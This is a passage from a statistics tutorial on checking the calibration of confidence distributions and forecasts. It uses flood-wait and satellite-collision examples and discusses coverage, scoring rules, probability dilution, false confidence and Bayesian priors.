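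The plot lies below the diagonal if the upper limits are too low at every level, and above it if they are too high. If the distribution is too narrow on both sides, the plot starts above the diagonal and crosses below it in the middle. If the distribution is too wide, the plot crosses in the opposite direction. For the five bus runs, the normal curve that treats the standard error as exact is too narrow, so its plot is at about 0.09 at the 5% level and only 0.91 at the 95% level. The difference between these two heights is the 82% coverage given earlier for its 90% interval.

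Random variation makes even a valid method's plot stray a little from the diagonal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the two. With m simulated samples, a valid method's gap exceeds √(ln 40 / (2m)) at most 5% of the time. For 10,000 samples this threshold is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of several percentage points indicates a fault in the method.

### Coverage of the flood intervals

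The four flood intervals can be checked without a simulation, because the ratio of the estimate to the true average has a known distribution. The following figures hold for any true average, as long as the waits are exponential.

| Nominal 90% interval | Actual coverage | True wait above the upper limit | True wait below the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pivot | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Likelihood | 89.4% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
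| Percentile bootstrap | 85.4% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Normal | 83.5% | 16.5% | under 0.1% |

When the bootstrap and normal intervals miss the true wait, it is almost always because their upper limit is below it. The width of both intervals is proportional to the estimate, so when five waits happen to average much less than the true value, the interval is both too low and too narrow. When the average is too high, the interval is wide and usually still reaches down to the true value.

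Total coverage makes these methods look better than they are. The bootstrap interval's upper limit should fail 5% of the time but fails 14% of the time, even though the interval's 85% coverage may seem tolerable. The Singh plot makes this error easy to see because the bootstrap's curve is below the diagonal throughout, at 0.38 for the 50% level and 0.86 for the 95% level.

The same check works for forecasts. The analyst draws a sixth wait in each simulated sample and records the height of the predictive distribution at that wait. The exact predictive distribution follows the diagonal. The plug-in forecast stays close to the diagonal for short waits and then falls below it. At the 90% level, its coverage is only the 85% given earlier.

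### Checking more than one truth

Simulating with one true parameter value is enough for the flood example, but other methods can work well at some values and badly at others. Wimbush and colleagues therefore repeat the simulation across the plausible range of values and plot the worst result at each confidence level. A method that passes is safe throughout that range, but the plot doesn't show how overcautious it is at any one value.

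Their examples include a success rate estimated from ten trials. A common Bayesian method gives a smooth curve that looks like a confidence distribution, but its 45% limit covers the true rate as little as 33% of the time. The pair of bracketing curves used earlier for count data passes the coverage check.

They also tested an upper limit for the mean from ProUCL, a software package for environmental data. The limit is supposed to work for data of almost any shape, although the documentation includes a warning about highly skewed data. When each of five readings has an 80% chance of being zero and is otherwise a fixed positive number, the 95% limit covers the true mean only 67% of the time. This is because about a third of such samples are all zeros, so their standard deviation is zero and the limit is zero too.

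A simulation checks only the quantity whose height the analyst records. A method can pass the check for each coordinate of a point but fail it for the distance, as in the earlier length problem. This kind of failure produces the false confidence in the satellite example.

### Where past outcomes fell

The analyst needs past forecasts and their outcomes to check whether the waits between real floods follow an exponential distribution, because simulation cannot test this. The usual check calculates the probability each forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred, known as the probability integral transform (PIT). If the next flood arrives after 16 years, the PIT value is 0.75, because the forecast gave a 75% chance of a wait no longer than that.

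PIT values from many good forecasts should be uniform. A U-shaped histogram means too many outcomes fell in the tails, so the forecasts were overconfident. A hump in the middle means the forecasts were too wide, and a slope means they were biased. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) combined four models of US inflation from 1961 to 2014 and found few PIT values above 0.8, because the combined forecast tended to predict too much inflation.

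*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) folds each PIT value U into |2U − 1|, the same formula that turns a cumulative curve into a confidence curve. The folded value is the level of the smallest central interval that contains the outcome. The share of folded values below 0.90 is therefore the share of 90% intervals that contained the outcome, and graphing this share against the level shows the coverage at every level.

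Valentin recommends a one-sided test when safety is at stake, since intervals that are too narrow are more dangerous than intervals that are too wide. He also advises setting a tolerance, typically 1 to 5 percentage points, because with enough data, a test without one will reject any approximate model, even if its error is harmless.

These tests assume that the PIT values are independent. Twelve monthly forecasts of the same flood share one outcome, so they are far less informative than forecasts of twelve floods. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) provides a test for sequences of forecasts of the same outcome. The test replaces the PIT values with synthetic ones that should be independent and uniform if the forecasts are calibrated.

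A forecaster who finds a consistent error can correct it. If only 80% of outcomes fell below past 90% bounds, the forecaster can relabel those bounds as 80% bounds, and do the same at other levels. Wu and Griffin tried six versions of this correction on the inflation forecasts, and all six sets of corrected forecasts passed the uniformity tests. But none of the versions significantly improved the log score (explained below) for exchange-rate forecasts that were already close to calibrated, and some made it worse.

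### How little ten or twenty forecasts can show

Suppose nine of a forecaster's ten 90% intervals contained the outcome. The observed coverage is exactly 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 55% to nearly 100%. With 18 successes out of 20, it runs from 68% to 99%.

If the forecasts are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. To flag a well-calibrated forecaster no more than 5% of the time, a reviewer can flag anyone with six or fewer successes out of 10, or 15 or fewer out of 20. The table shows how often these rules flag a forecaster.

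| True coverage of the "90%" intervals | Alarm after 10 forecasts | Alarm after 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4% |
| 85% | 5% | 17% |
| 80% | 12% | 37% |
| 70% | 35% | 76% |

A reviewer who checks only ten forecasts will usually fail to notice that someone's 90% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time. If the true coverage is 85%, about the level of the percentile bootstrap, the reviewer would need roughly 250 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall.

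Checking the whole distribution has the same limitation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is about 0.30 for 20 forecasts, so coverage can differ from the stated level by almost 30 percentage points without failing the test. The threshold is still 0.14 for 100 forecasts and 0.07 for a year of daily forecasts.

Many real evaluations are this small. *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Hypertension Prevalence and Mean Total Cholesterol in Chinese Men* had 5 to 18 forecasts for each target and horizon. For hypertension five years ahead, a standard time-series model's 80% intervals contained the outcome in two of five cases, and its 95% intervals did in all five. Even perfect 80% intervals would contain two or fewer of five outcomes 6% of the time, so the researchers sensibly drew no statistical conclusions from the coverage figures. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Methodology* also warns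 that short records reduce the power of its tests.

With so few outcomes, a simulation of the method and an argument for the model are better evidence than the track record.

### Proper scoring rules

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster who ignores snowfall and gives the same long-run distribution of river levels every spring can be perfectly calibrated. A scoring rule penalizes each forecast based on its distribution and the outcome, which rewards precision as well as calibration. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe.

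The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the whole cumulative curve F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y, and 0 otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give an equivalent form:

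CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, and the second allows for the forecast's own spread. The result is in the units of the outcome, and for a point forecast it is simply the absolute error. If the next flood comes after 16 years, the predictive distribution scores 4.8 years, the plug-in forecast 5.0 and the bare forecast "10 years" 6.0.

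One outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, so forecasters compare average scores over the same set of events. A forecaster who knows the true distribution will have the best average in the long run under any proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

For example, when the true average wait between floods on a river is 10 years, forecasts made from five waits have the following average CRPS over repeated samples.

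| Forecast | Average CRPS (years) |
|---|---|
| True distribution | 5.00 |
| Plug-in | 5.47 |
| Exact predictive distribution | 5.56 |
| Point estimate alone | 8.04 |

The plug-in forecast scores slightly better than the predictive distribution on the CRPS, even though its upper bounds are too low. The predictive distribution scores clearly better on the log score, as the earlier comparison of expected losses showed. The log score heavily penalizes a forecast that gives too little density to a very long wait, while the CRPS is less sensitive to the tails. A planner who worries about unusually long waits should therefore prefer the log score or check the upper bounds directly.

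Wu and Griffin point out that simply restricting the log score to the extreme events that matter most, or giving those events extra weight, makes it improper, so forecasters could gain by exaggerating. Statisticians have designed other scores that focus on one region of outcomes and remain proper.

### Good averages can hide bad periods

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In one of Wu and Griffin's simulations, the forecasts alternated between periods of being too wide and too narrow, but the overall PIT histogram was nearly flat.

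Real forecasts show the same problem. In *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, a study of 23 countries, one standard type of 95% interval contained 93% of outcomes over the whole year, but 99% in autumn and only 85% in winter, when deaths are hardest to predict.

FluSight, a US programme for forecasting influenza, had a similar weakness. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the combined forecast's 95% intervals covered 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead in 2022–23. Almost all the individual models were overconfident, and coverage fell when hospital admissions were changing quickly. In England, forecasters' 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes during the winter of 2024–25, but *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter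 2024-25 in England* reports that coverage fell in mid-November, when influenza rose earlier than expected.

Analysts can look for such failures by grouping forecasts before testing them. Valentin groups them by stated uncertainty, because overconfidence is especially dangerous when the stated uncertainty is lowest. Analysts can also group forecasts by season, forecast horizon or speed of change. Each group has fewer outcomes than the full set, so the binomial sampling error is larger.

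### A wrong model or a changed process

A simulation that draws its data from the assumed model cannot show that the model is wrong. Suppose floods on the river come in clusters, so the waits between them have a standard deviation 1.4 times their average. The exponential model assumes the two are equal. If the waits follow a gamma distribution with that larger spread, the "exact" 90% interval has only 75% coverage. If they are more regular, with a standard deviation 0.7 times the average, its coverage is about 98%. Five waits are far too few to tell these cases apart, but the analyst can at least simulate from several plausible models and report how much the coverage changes.

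A correct model can fail later if the process changes. If a new dam doubles the average wait after the fifth flood, the next wait falls below its exact 90% upper bound only 72% of the time.

New cases can also differ from those in the forecasting record. Xie and Zheng fitted four models to 300 simulated cases and used conformal prediction to make 95% intervals. All four had at least 96% coverage for new cases from the same population. They then shifted both predictor variables upward by nearly three standard deviations. The correct model's intervals still covered 98.5% of outcomes, but coverage fell to 81% for a model that omitted one predictor, 34.5% for one with the wrong formula, and 33% for one with no predictors. High coverage in the original population therefore could not have distinguished the correct model from the other three.

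A forecast can fail because of its assumptions as well as its model. Taylor's speech *Central reservations* describes the Bank of England's central forecast as a "what-if" exercise that assumes a path for energy prices and other conditions. The Bank's evaluation attributed much of the peak inflation error in late 2022 to energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and to other global factors. Users of such a forecast need to know whether its stated uncertainty includes the chance that the assumptions will be wrong. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) examines the Bank's broader record and finds its published distributions relatively well calibrated for inflation but less so for economic growth.

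### Choices made after seeing the data

Coverage guarantees assume that the analyst would have reported an interval for the same quantity whatever the data showed. Suppose a planner examines ten independent rivers, all with the same true average wait, and reports only the one with the shortest observed average. Each river's exact interval has 90% coverage, but the interval for the chosen river has only 60%, because the planner has selected the sample most likely to be misleadingly short. A Singh plot for a single river would still show correct coverage, so it would not reveal this problem.

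The same thing happens when analysts try several models and calculate intervals as if they had always planned to use the one they chose. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) corrects for this in the lasso, a method that selects variables for a regression, by using the distribution of the estimate across only those samples that would have led to the same selection. *Post-selection inference in generalized linear models via parametric programming* (2026) applies the approach to a wider class of models. The relevant distribution is a normal distribution restricted to the values compatible with the selection. Evaluating its cumulative distribution function at the estimate gives a pivot, from which the confidence interval follows in the usual way.

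These corrections require a selection rule that the analyst can write down, so they cannot account for an informal search through datasets, start dates and models. Simulating the whole search from a fitted model is not a reliable substitute. *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007) explains that the distribution of an estimate after selection typically depends on the unknown parameters, often in a complicated way. The simplest protection is to choose the model on one part of the data and calculate the interval from another, although a record of five floods has little data to split.

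If a forecaster adjusts a model until its PIT values for past outcomes look uniform, those values can no longer be used to test the model. Testing it requires outcomes that played no part in the adjustment.

### Uncertainty about the forecast distribution itself

A forecaster can also show how much the forecast distribution might change with different data. Harris, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Construction and Visualization of Optimal Confidence Sets for Frequentist Distributional Forecasts*, start with a confidence region for the model's parameters. Each point in that region implies a forecast distribution, and these distributions together form a confidence set for the true one. The researchers show the distributions on the edge of the set in an animation.

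For the floods, the 90% set contains every exponential distribution with an average between 5.5 and 25.4 years. Across this set, the chance of waiting more than 20 years for the next flood ranges from 3% to 45%, while the predictive distribution gives 19%.

In more complicated models, the shape can change too. Harris and colleagues simulated 100 observations from a model that switches between two levels. The estimated forecast distribution placed most of its probability near zero, but many distributions on the edge of the 95% set had two peaks, with the most probable values away from zero. They also compared two models of US share prices and found that parameter uncertainty could change which model scored better.

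Their confidence regions rely on a large-sample approximation centred on the estimate. With five floods, this would reproduce the normal interval and its poor coverage, so a small sample needs a set of distributions built from an exact or likelihood-based interval. Both kinds of set include only distributions that the chosen model allows. If the exponential model is in doubt, the forecaster should add distributions from other plausible models to the display.

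## A worked comparison with Bayesian analysis: satellite collisions

Satellite operators face the length problem described earlier whenever they estimate how closely two objects in orbit will pass. Noise inflates the measured distance, which makes a collision look less likely than it is. The standard calculation updates a prior with the tracking data to produce a posterior, so it is Bayesian, although its users rarely call it that. A confidence distribution gives a very different answer from the same data.

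### Forecasting a close approach

Predicted positions in orbit are typically uncertain by hundreds of metres, while most satellites are a few metres across. Two objects often approach at more than 10 kilometres per second, so their paths are almost straight during the encounter, and whether they collide depends only on the sideways gap between them. Analysts therefore work in a plane perpendicular to the relative motion, with one object at the centre. The other will cross this plane at an unknown point θ = (θ₁, θ₂). Its distance from the centre, δ = √(θ₁² + θ₂²), is the miss distance, and the objects collide if δ is less than their combined radius R.

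The tracking data give a predicted crossing point y, and analysts treat its errors as normal and of known size. They centre a normal density with that spread on y and calculate how much of it falls within R of the other satellite's centre. The result is the probability of collision, which NASA's *Conjunction Risk Assessment* describes as the most widely used measure of how likely a collision is. Operators typically manoeuvre if it reaches 1 in 10,000, according to *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*.

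The bell curve describes how predictions scatter around the true crossing point. Using it instead to describe where the true point lies, given one prediction, requires a prior. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard calculation tacitly assumes a flat prior, which treats every point of the plane as equally likely beforehand.

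### Probability dilution

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) calculates the collision probability at four noise levels when the predicted miss distance is five times the combined radius. Noise here is the standard deviation of the error in each coordinate.

| Noise ÷ combined radius | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.21% |
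| 3.5 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.12% |
| 160 | 0.002% |

With little noise, the density is a narrow spike that barely reaches the collision circle. More noise spreads some of the density over the circle, which raises the calculated probability of a collision. Even more noise spreads it so thinly that little remains over the circle, and the probability falls. Engineers call this fall probability dilution. It seems to imply that an operator could make a satellite safer by tracking it less accurately.

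Large noise also limits the computed collision probability. Even if the data predict a perfect head-on collision, it cannot exceed 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²), where σ is the noise. When σ is ten times R, the maximum is 0.5%, so the analyst will be at least 99.5% confident of a miss whatever the data show.

Balch and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic makes sense if the satellites' paths vary. If two satellites are on course to collide and one fires a faulty thruster in a random direction, a bigger push makes a collision less likely. Noise in the data doesn't change where the satellites go.

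Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions of a head-on collision, with a combined radius of 10 metres and noise of 100 metres. The computed probability fell below 1 in 10,000 in 2% of the predictions. An operator who took that threshold as the chance of wrongly dismissing a collision would understate it by a factor of 200. The error also depends on the noise, so no single threshold corrects it. NASA's analysts have used a higher threshold, 4.4 in 10,000, to flag high-risk cases. Balch and colleagues found that it flags 91% of head-on collisions when the noise is ten times the combined radius and 65% when it is twenty times. It flags none when the noise is more than about 34 times the combined radius.

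In February 2009 the American satellite Iridium 33 and the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 collided. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, analysed a version of this encounter with a predicted miss distance of 698 metres and obtained a collision probability of about 1 in 87,000, well below the usual threshold for action. They see no paradox in dilution, because they treat the computed probability as an estimate. Under their model the true probability is either 0 or 1, since the paths are fixed, and the estimate approaches the true value as the noise disappears. But they object that the estimate is biased towards making the encounter look safe.

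### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that something similar can happen with nearly any distribution for a continuous parameter. Let Bel(A) be the belief that a distribution computed from the data gives to the statement that the parameter lies in the set A. Their theorem applies if the distribution has a density with a finite peak. For any true value θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ for which

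P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p

where P is the share of repeated samples when θ is the true value. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.99, for example, some false statement receives at least 95% belief in at least 99% of samples.

The proof constructs such a statement in three steps:

1. The peak of the density varies from sample to sample. Choose a height η that it stays below in at least a share p of samples.
2. Take a region B around the true value with size α/η. In those samples the belief in B is at most its size times the peak height, which is at most α.
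3. Let A be everything outside B. Belief in A and belief in B must add up to 1, so A receives at least 1 − α. But A is false, because the true value is in B.

For example, suppose the river's true average wait between floods is 10 years. The statement "the average is not between 9.9 and 10.1 years" is then false, but the exact confidence distribution gives it more than 98% confidence for every possible set of five waits, because so narrow a range always receives little confidence.

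That statement would not matter to anyone planning an embankment. The theorem proves that bad statements exist, but it does not identify which practical questions are affected or how badly. Balch and colleagues accept this and advise analysts to check each question by simulating repeated data. The check matters for satellites because the question concerns a small target and the noise is large.

### Two answers from one prediction

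*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020), a comment on that paper, reduces the problem to a case with an exact solution. The two coordinates have independent normal errors, each with standard deviation σ = 2.5. The predicted distance, ‖y‖, is 5, and the objects collide if the true distance is below 2.

Let Γ₂(x, ν) be the cumulative distribution function at x of a non-central chi-square variable with 2 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of two squared normal variables with variance 1, whose squared means add up to ν. The flat-prior posterior for the distance is

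B(δ) = Γ₂(δ²/σ², ‖y‖²/σ²)

and the confidence distribution is

C(δ) = 1 − Γ₂(‖y‖²/σ², δ²/σ²)

The posterior holds the prediction fixed and lets the true point scatter around it. The confidence distribution instead holds the true distance fixed and gives the probability that noise would produce a predicted distance greater than 5.

| | Confidence distribution | Flat-prior posterior |
|---|---|---|
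| Collision (distance below 2) | 0.222 | 0.050 |
| Median distance | 4.29 | 5.61 |
| 90% interval | 0 to 8.63 | 2.01 to 9.57 |

The confidence distribution puts more than four times as much weight on a collision as the posterior does. Its interval starts at zero because 13.5% of the confidence is at exactly zero, since even if the true distance were zero, the predicted distance would exceed 5 in 13.5% of samples. The true distance was 1.99, which is just outside the posterior interval.

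A single example is weak evidence, so Cunen and colleagues simulated 100,000 predictions at each of a range of noise levels, keeping the true distance at 1.99, just close enough for a collision. The posterior's average probability of a miss rose steadily with the noise. At a noise level of 2.5, the posterior gave a miss more than 95% probability in about 22% of samples, and above about 6.2 it did so in every sample. The confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only 5% of samples at every noise level.

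### Why a flat prior is not flat on distance

A prior that treats all points of the plane as equally likely makes larger distances from the centre more likely than smaller ones. The ring of points between 10 and 11 units from the centre has 21 times the area of the disc within 1 unit, so it gets 21 times the prior probability. If the prior covers a disc of radius 100, only 0.04% of it lies within 2 units of the centre. Elkantassi and Davison note that on an unlimited plane this share shrinks to zero, so the analyst starts out believing that the objects will pass infinitely far apart.

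Noise adds 2σ² to the squared distance on average, which is 12.5 here, so a sensible correction would subtract 12.5 from the observed 25. The posterior mean of the squared distance instead adds 12.5, giving 37.5. This shift in the wrong direction is why the posterior median distance, 5.61, is higher than the predicted distance of 5. With k coordinates, the posterior mean of the squared distance is too high by 2kσ² on average.

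If we spread the prior evenly over distances and directions instead of over points, the posterior probability of a collision rises from 0.05 to 0.20, close to the confidence distribution's 0.222. Most of the disagreement in this example therefore comes from the choice of prior. This prior slows dilution but does not prevent it, since the posterior probability of a collision still falls towards zero as the noise grows.

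The confidence distribution behaves in the opposite way. For the four noise levels in the dilution table, its confidence in a collision is 1.6%, 38%, 97% and 99.95%. The 97% means only that the data provide almost no evidence against a collision, so a manager who read it as the chance of a collision would be badly misled. With very noisy data, the confidence in a collision is close to uniform between 0 and 1 over repeated samples, whether or not the objects are going to collide. Carpenter and colleagues give the same warning about p-values for a collision, which are often between 10% and 50% several days before an encounter.

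### Are confidence distributions affected too?

Balch and colleagues count confidence distributions among the affected methods. They blame additivity, the rule that belief in a statement and belief in its opposite must add up to 1. An analyst with poor data may have little reason to believe that two satellites will collide, but additivity then forces the analyst to believe strongly that they will miss. Martin (2016) argues in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* that every method that represents beliefs as ordinary probabilities has this fault.

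Cunen and colleagues replied that confidence distributions are free of false confidence, at least for interval statements, because confidence intervals have guaranteed coverage. The original team, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), disagreed in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*. They tested the statement that the distance is either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. When they simulated data with a true distance of 2, which makes the statement false, the confidence distribution still tended to give it high confidence. For the single prediction in the worked example, the confidence distribution gives this statement 91% confidence.

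The reply is correct, and the claim that confidence distributions are free of false confidence is too broad. A confidence interval keeps its coverage because its endpoints move with the data, but this guarantee doesn't limit how often the distribution will wrongly rule out a fixed range such as 1.5 to 2.5. The guarantee does cover statements with one threshold. If the true distance is below 2, the confidence distribution assigns more than 95% confidence to a miss in at most 5% of samples. Martin and colleagues concede that a satellite operator needs only this kind of statement. The guarantee also covers a planner's question of whether the average wait between floods exceeds 20 years, but not whether it lies between 9 and 11 years.

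They also offer a repair that uses the confidence curve. The plausibility of each distance is

pl(δ) = 1 − |2C(δ) − 1|

and the belief in a statement is 1 minus the highest plausibility among the values that contradict it. In the worked example, the most plausible distance that contradicts a miss is 2, with a plausibility of 0.44, so the belief in a miss is 0.56. The belief in a collision is 0, because the median of 4.29 contradicts it and has a plausibility of 1. The remaining 0.44 goes to neither side. Under this rule, belief in the false statement about 1.5 and 2.5 drops from 91% to 46%. The price is that beliefs no longer behave like probabilities, so an analyst cannot use them to calculate an expected cost in the ordinary way.

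### The case for a low prior

A Bayesian can answer that collisions are rare, so poor data should leave the estimated probability of one low. Hejduk and colleagues compare the situation to two cars parked somewhere in a large car park. Without further information, they are unlikely to be side by side. The probability is low because the car park is large, and better information might still show that they are side by side. Carpenter and colleagues estimate the prior probability of a collision by dividing the area of the collision circle by the area that analysts screen for close approaches, which often gives about one in a million.

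Balch and colleagues measure the share of real collisions that a method would miss, while Bayesians measure the share of encounters with a given computed probability that end in a collision. If crossing points are spread evenly over the screened area, the flat-prior calculation does well by the Bayesian measure, because about 1 in 10,000 of the encounters rated at 1 in 10,000 would end in a collision. But it can still miss most collisions when the data are poor. In the simulation with 100 metres of noise, it missed 2% of head-on collisions. With a prior collision probability of one in a million, that is about one missed collision in 50 million such encounters.

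This defence depends on the prior matching the real frequency of close passes. Balch and colleagues accept that such a prior would let operators control the number of collisions, but doubt that anyone will have one soon. Carpenter and colleagues tried to estimate one from past encounters and got an average miss distance of 5.3 kilometres, which they found surprisingly small and suspected was a numerical artefact. They also restricted the flat prior to the screened area, which usually made little difference to the computed probability. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding collision probabilities over many encounters may not give the expected long-run number of collisions, because the calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption.

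### How NASA's analysts use the number

Hejduk and colleagues, writing for NASA's collision-risk programme, read a low collision probability as "safe" when the data are precise and as "no conclusion" when the data are diluted. In both cases they recommend leaving the satellite where it is. They assume that the objects will miss, and that an operator needs clear evidence to justify a manoeuvre, which interrupts the mission and carries its own risks. They add that operators already accept a collision risk far greater than the risk from tracked objects. At the time, about 500,000 pieces of debris were large enough to destroy a spacecraft, and the catalogue contained about 22,000 objects.

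Balch and colleagues propose drawing a confidence region around each object's predicted position and manoeuvring whenever the two regions overlap. With regions extending four standard deviations, at most 0.23% of encounters would end in a collision. They disclose that Balch's company has developed a proprietary risk algorithm based partly on this research. Hejduk and colleagues tried a similar rule, with a 95% region for the relative position, on about 11,000 past encounters of 12 NASA spacecraft. Among the encounters with diluted probabilities, the usual threshold would have required 48 manoeuvres two days ahead, while the overlap rule would have required 364. Balch and colleagues answer that operators may not be able to make every manoeuvre, but that using a measure that does not distinguish ambiguity from confirmed safety does not solve the problem.

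P-values for the miss distance, which come from the same reasoning as the confidence distribution, have a similar problem. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues, in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, proved that their p-value is never smaller than the computed collision probability. They compared the two on about 76,000 real encounters, using data from around 12 hours before each one. The collision probability reached 1 in 10,000 in 315 cases, while the p-value reached it in more than 11,500. Raising the p-value's threshold to 10% still left about 5,200 alarms, and dismissed 79 of the 315 cases flagged by the collision probability. None of the encounters ended in a collision, so the data cannot show which of those 79 dismissals would have been mistakes.

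Carpenter and colleagues altered 19,317 real encounters to create equal numbers of hits and misses, so that they could compare the methods against known outcomes. Both methods separated hits from misses well when the misses were far from the collision circle, but when the misses were close, the p-value raised fewer false alarms for the same share of missed collisions. This suggests that many of the p-value's extra alarms on real data come from applying a threshold designed for a different number. The researchers propose a p-value threshold of around 1% and want tests on a much larger set of past encounters to find out whether operators could tolerate the false alarms.

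## Choosing between a confidence distribution and a Bayesian posterior

Confidence distributions and Bayesian posteriors gave very different chances of a satellite collision, but they can give exactly the same answer for the five floods. Whether they agree depends mostly on the prior, so choosing between them largely means deciding whether to use a prior.

### Where the two agree

A Bayesian planner multiplies the likelihood by a prior. For five waits that add up to 50 years, the likelihood is proportional to θ^−5 exp(−50/θ), where θ is the long-run average wait. A common prior for a positive quantity is 1/θ, which treats an average between 1 and 10 years as just as likely as one between 10 and 100. The posterior density is then proportional to

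θ^−6 exp(−50/θ)

The slope of the exact confidence distribution has the same formula, so the Bayesian planner gets the same intervals and the same forecast for the next flood.

The prior 1/θ is flat on a log scale, and on that scale a change in θ shifts the distribution of the sample average without changing its shape. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, cite Dennis Lindley's 1958 proof that the confidence distribution and the posterior agree exactly only in problems of this form, assuming a sufficient statistic and a prior that does not depend on the data. Singh and Xie (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, call the agreement in such cases a mathematical coincidence. Bayesians tend to consider it more than that, because Welch and Peers showed in 1963 that an analyst can choose a prior so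 that posterior intervals have close to correct coverage.

In practice, the posterior and the confidence distribution often nearly agree. Hjort and Schweder describe a study by Lewis of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in which the two were indistinguishable. In *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results*, Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 355 published trials, mostly with very vague priors. One trial compared the leukaemia drug blinatumomab with chemotherapy and found a hazard ratio of 0.70 (below 1 favours the new treatment), with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.03. The original report called the difference not statistically significant. The posterior gave a 96% probability that the drug was better, and a confidence distribution gave similar results.

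But a vague prior does not guarantee that the posterior will agree with the confidence distribution. In his Nobel lecture in economics, published in 2012, Christopher Sims analysed a parameter that could not be negative, although a negative value fitted the data best. His flat prior gave a posterior with all its probability above zero. Hjort and Schweder's confidence distribution for the same parameter has 90% of its confidence at exactly zero, and they know of no prior that would reproduce it.

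The two can also differ because the rule for ending data collection affects the confidence distribution but not the posterior from a given prior, as in the earlier example of the fixed 50-year count.

### Adding what the planner already knows

Suppose that records from similar rivers nearby suggest longer waits, and that a hydrologist judges this evidence to be worth four floods in 80 years on the planner's own river. A prior with that weight is proportional to θ^−5 exp(−80/θ). Multiplying it by the likelihood adds the floods and the years together, giving nine floods in 130 years, so

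P(flood within five years) = 1 − (1 + 5/130)^−9 = 0.29

| | River's record | Prior alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods and years | 5 in 50 | 4 in 80 | 9 in 130 |
| Median for the average wait | 10.7 years | 21.8 years | 15.0 years |
| 90% interval for the average wait | 5.5 to 25.4 years | 10.3 to 58.6 years | 9.0 to 27.7 years |
| Average wait above 20 years | 11% | 57% | 21% |
| Flood within five years | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

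The prior almost doubles the probability that the average wait exceeds 20 years, the threshold for the embankment. With 500 recorded waits averaging 10 years, the same prior would lower the five-year chance only from 0.393 to 0.391.

If the extra four floods came from an old logbook for the same river, nobody would need a prior. A frequentist would pool all nine waits and get exactly the results in the last column. There is also little to dispute if the river is a random draw from a population whose averages are known. *Distributions for Parameters* notes that the result then follows from ordinary probability calculus, and that it is debatable whether to call the analysis Bayesian. Frequentists and Bayesians disagree about cases like the hydrologist's, where someone has to judge how much can be learned about this river from other rivers.

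How much the prior helps depends on whether it is roughly right. The table shows how often the combined 90% interval would contain the true average if the planner repeatedly drew five new waits and kept the same prior.

| True average wait | Coverage of the combined 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% |
| 8 years | 46% |
| 10 years | 77% |
| 15 years | 95% |
| 20 years | 98% |
| 40 years | 86% |

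The confidence distribution's interval has 90% coverage in every row. But when the true average is 20 years, its mean width is 40 years, compared with 26 for the combined interval, which also has higher coverage. When the true average is 5 years, the combined interval never contains it, because the interval's lower limit is never below 5.5. Under the prior, an average that short has a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

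The combined interval's coverage is exactly 90% when averaged over rivers drawn from the prior. *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) describes this as an automatic property of Bayesian inference. The confidence distribution's guarantee is stronger because it holds for each river separately, but its interval is wider than the combined one when the prior is right.

### The case for leaving the prior out

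A planner who has no regional records might still want a posterior and look for a prior that represents ignorance. A prior that is flat in the average wait between floods gives a 24% probability that the average exceeds 20 years. One that is flat in the logarithm of the average wait gives 11%, and one that is flat in the number of floods per year gives 4%. Under these three priors, the chance of a flood within five years is 32%, 38% and 44%, respectively.

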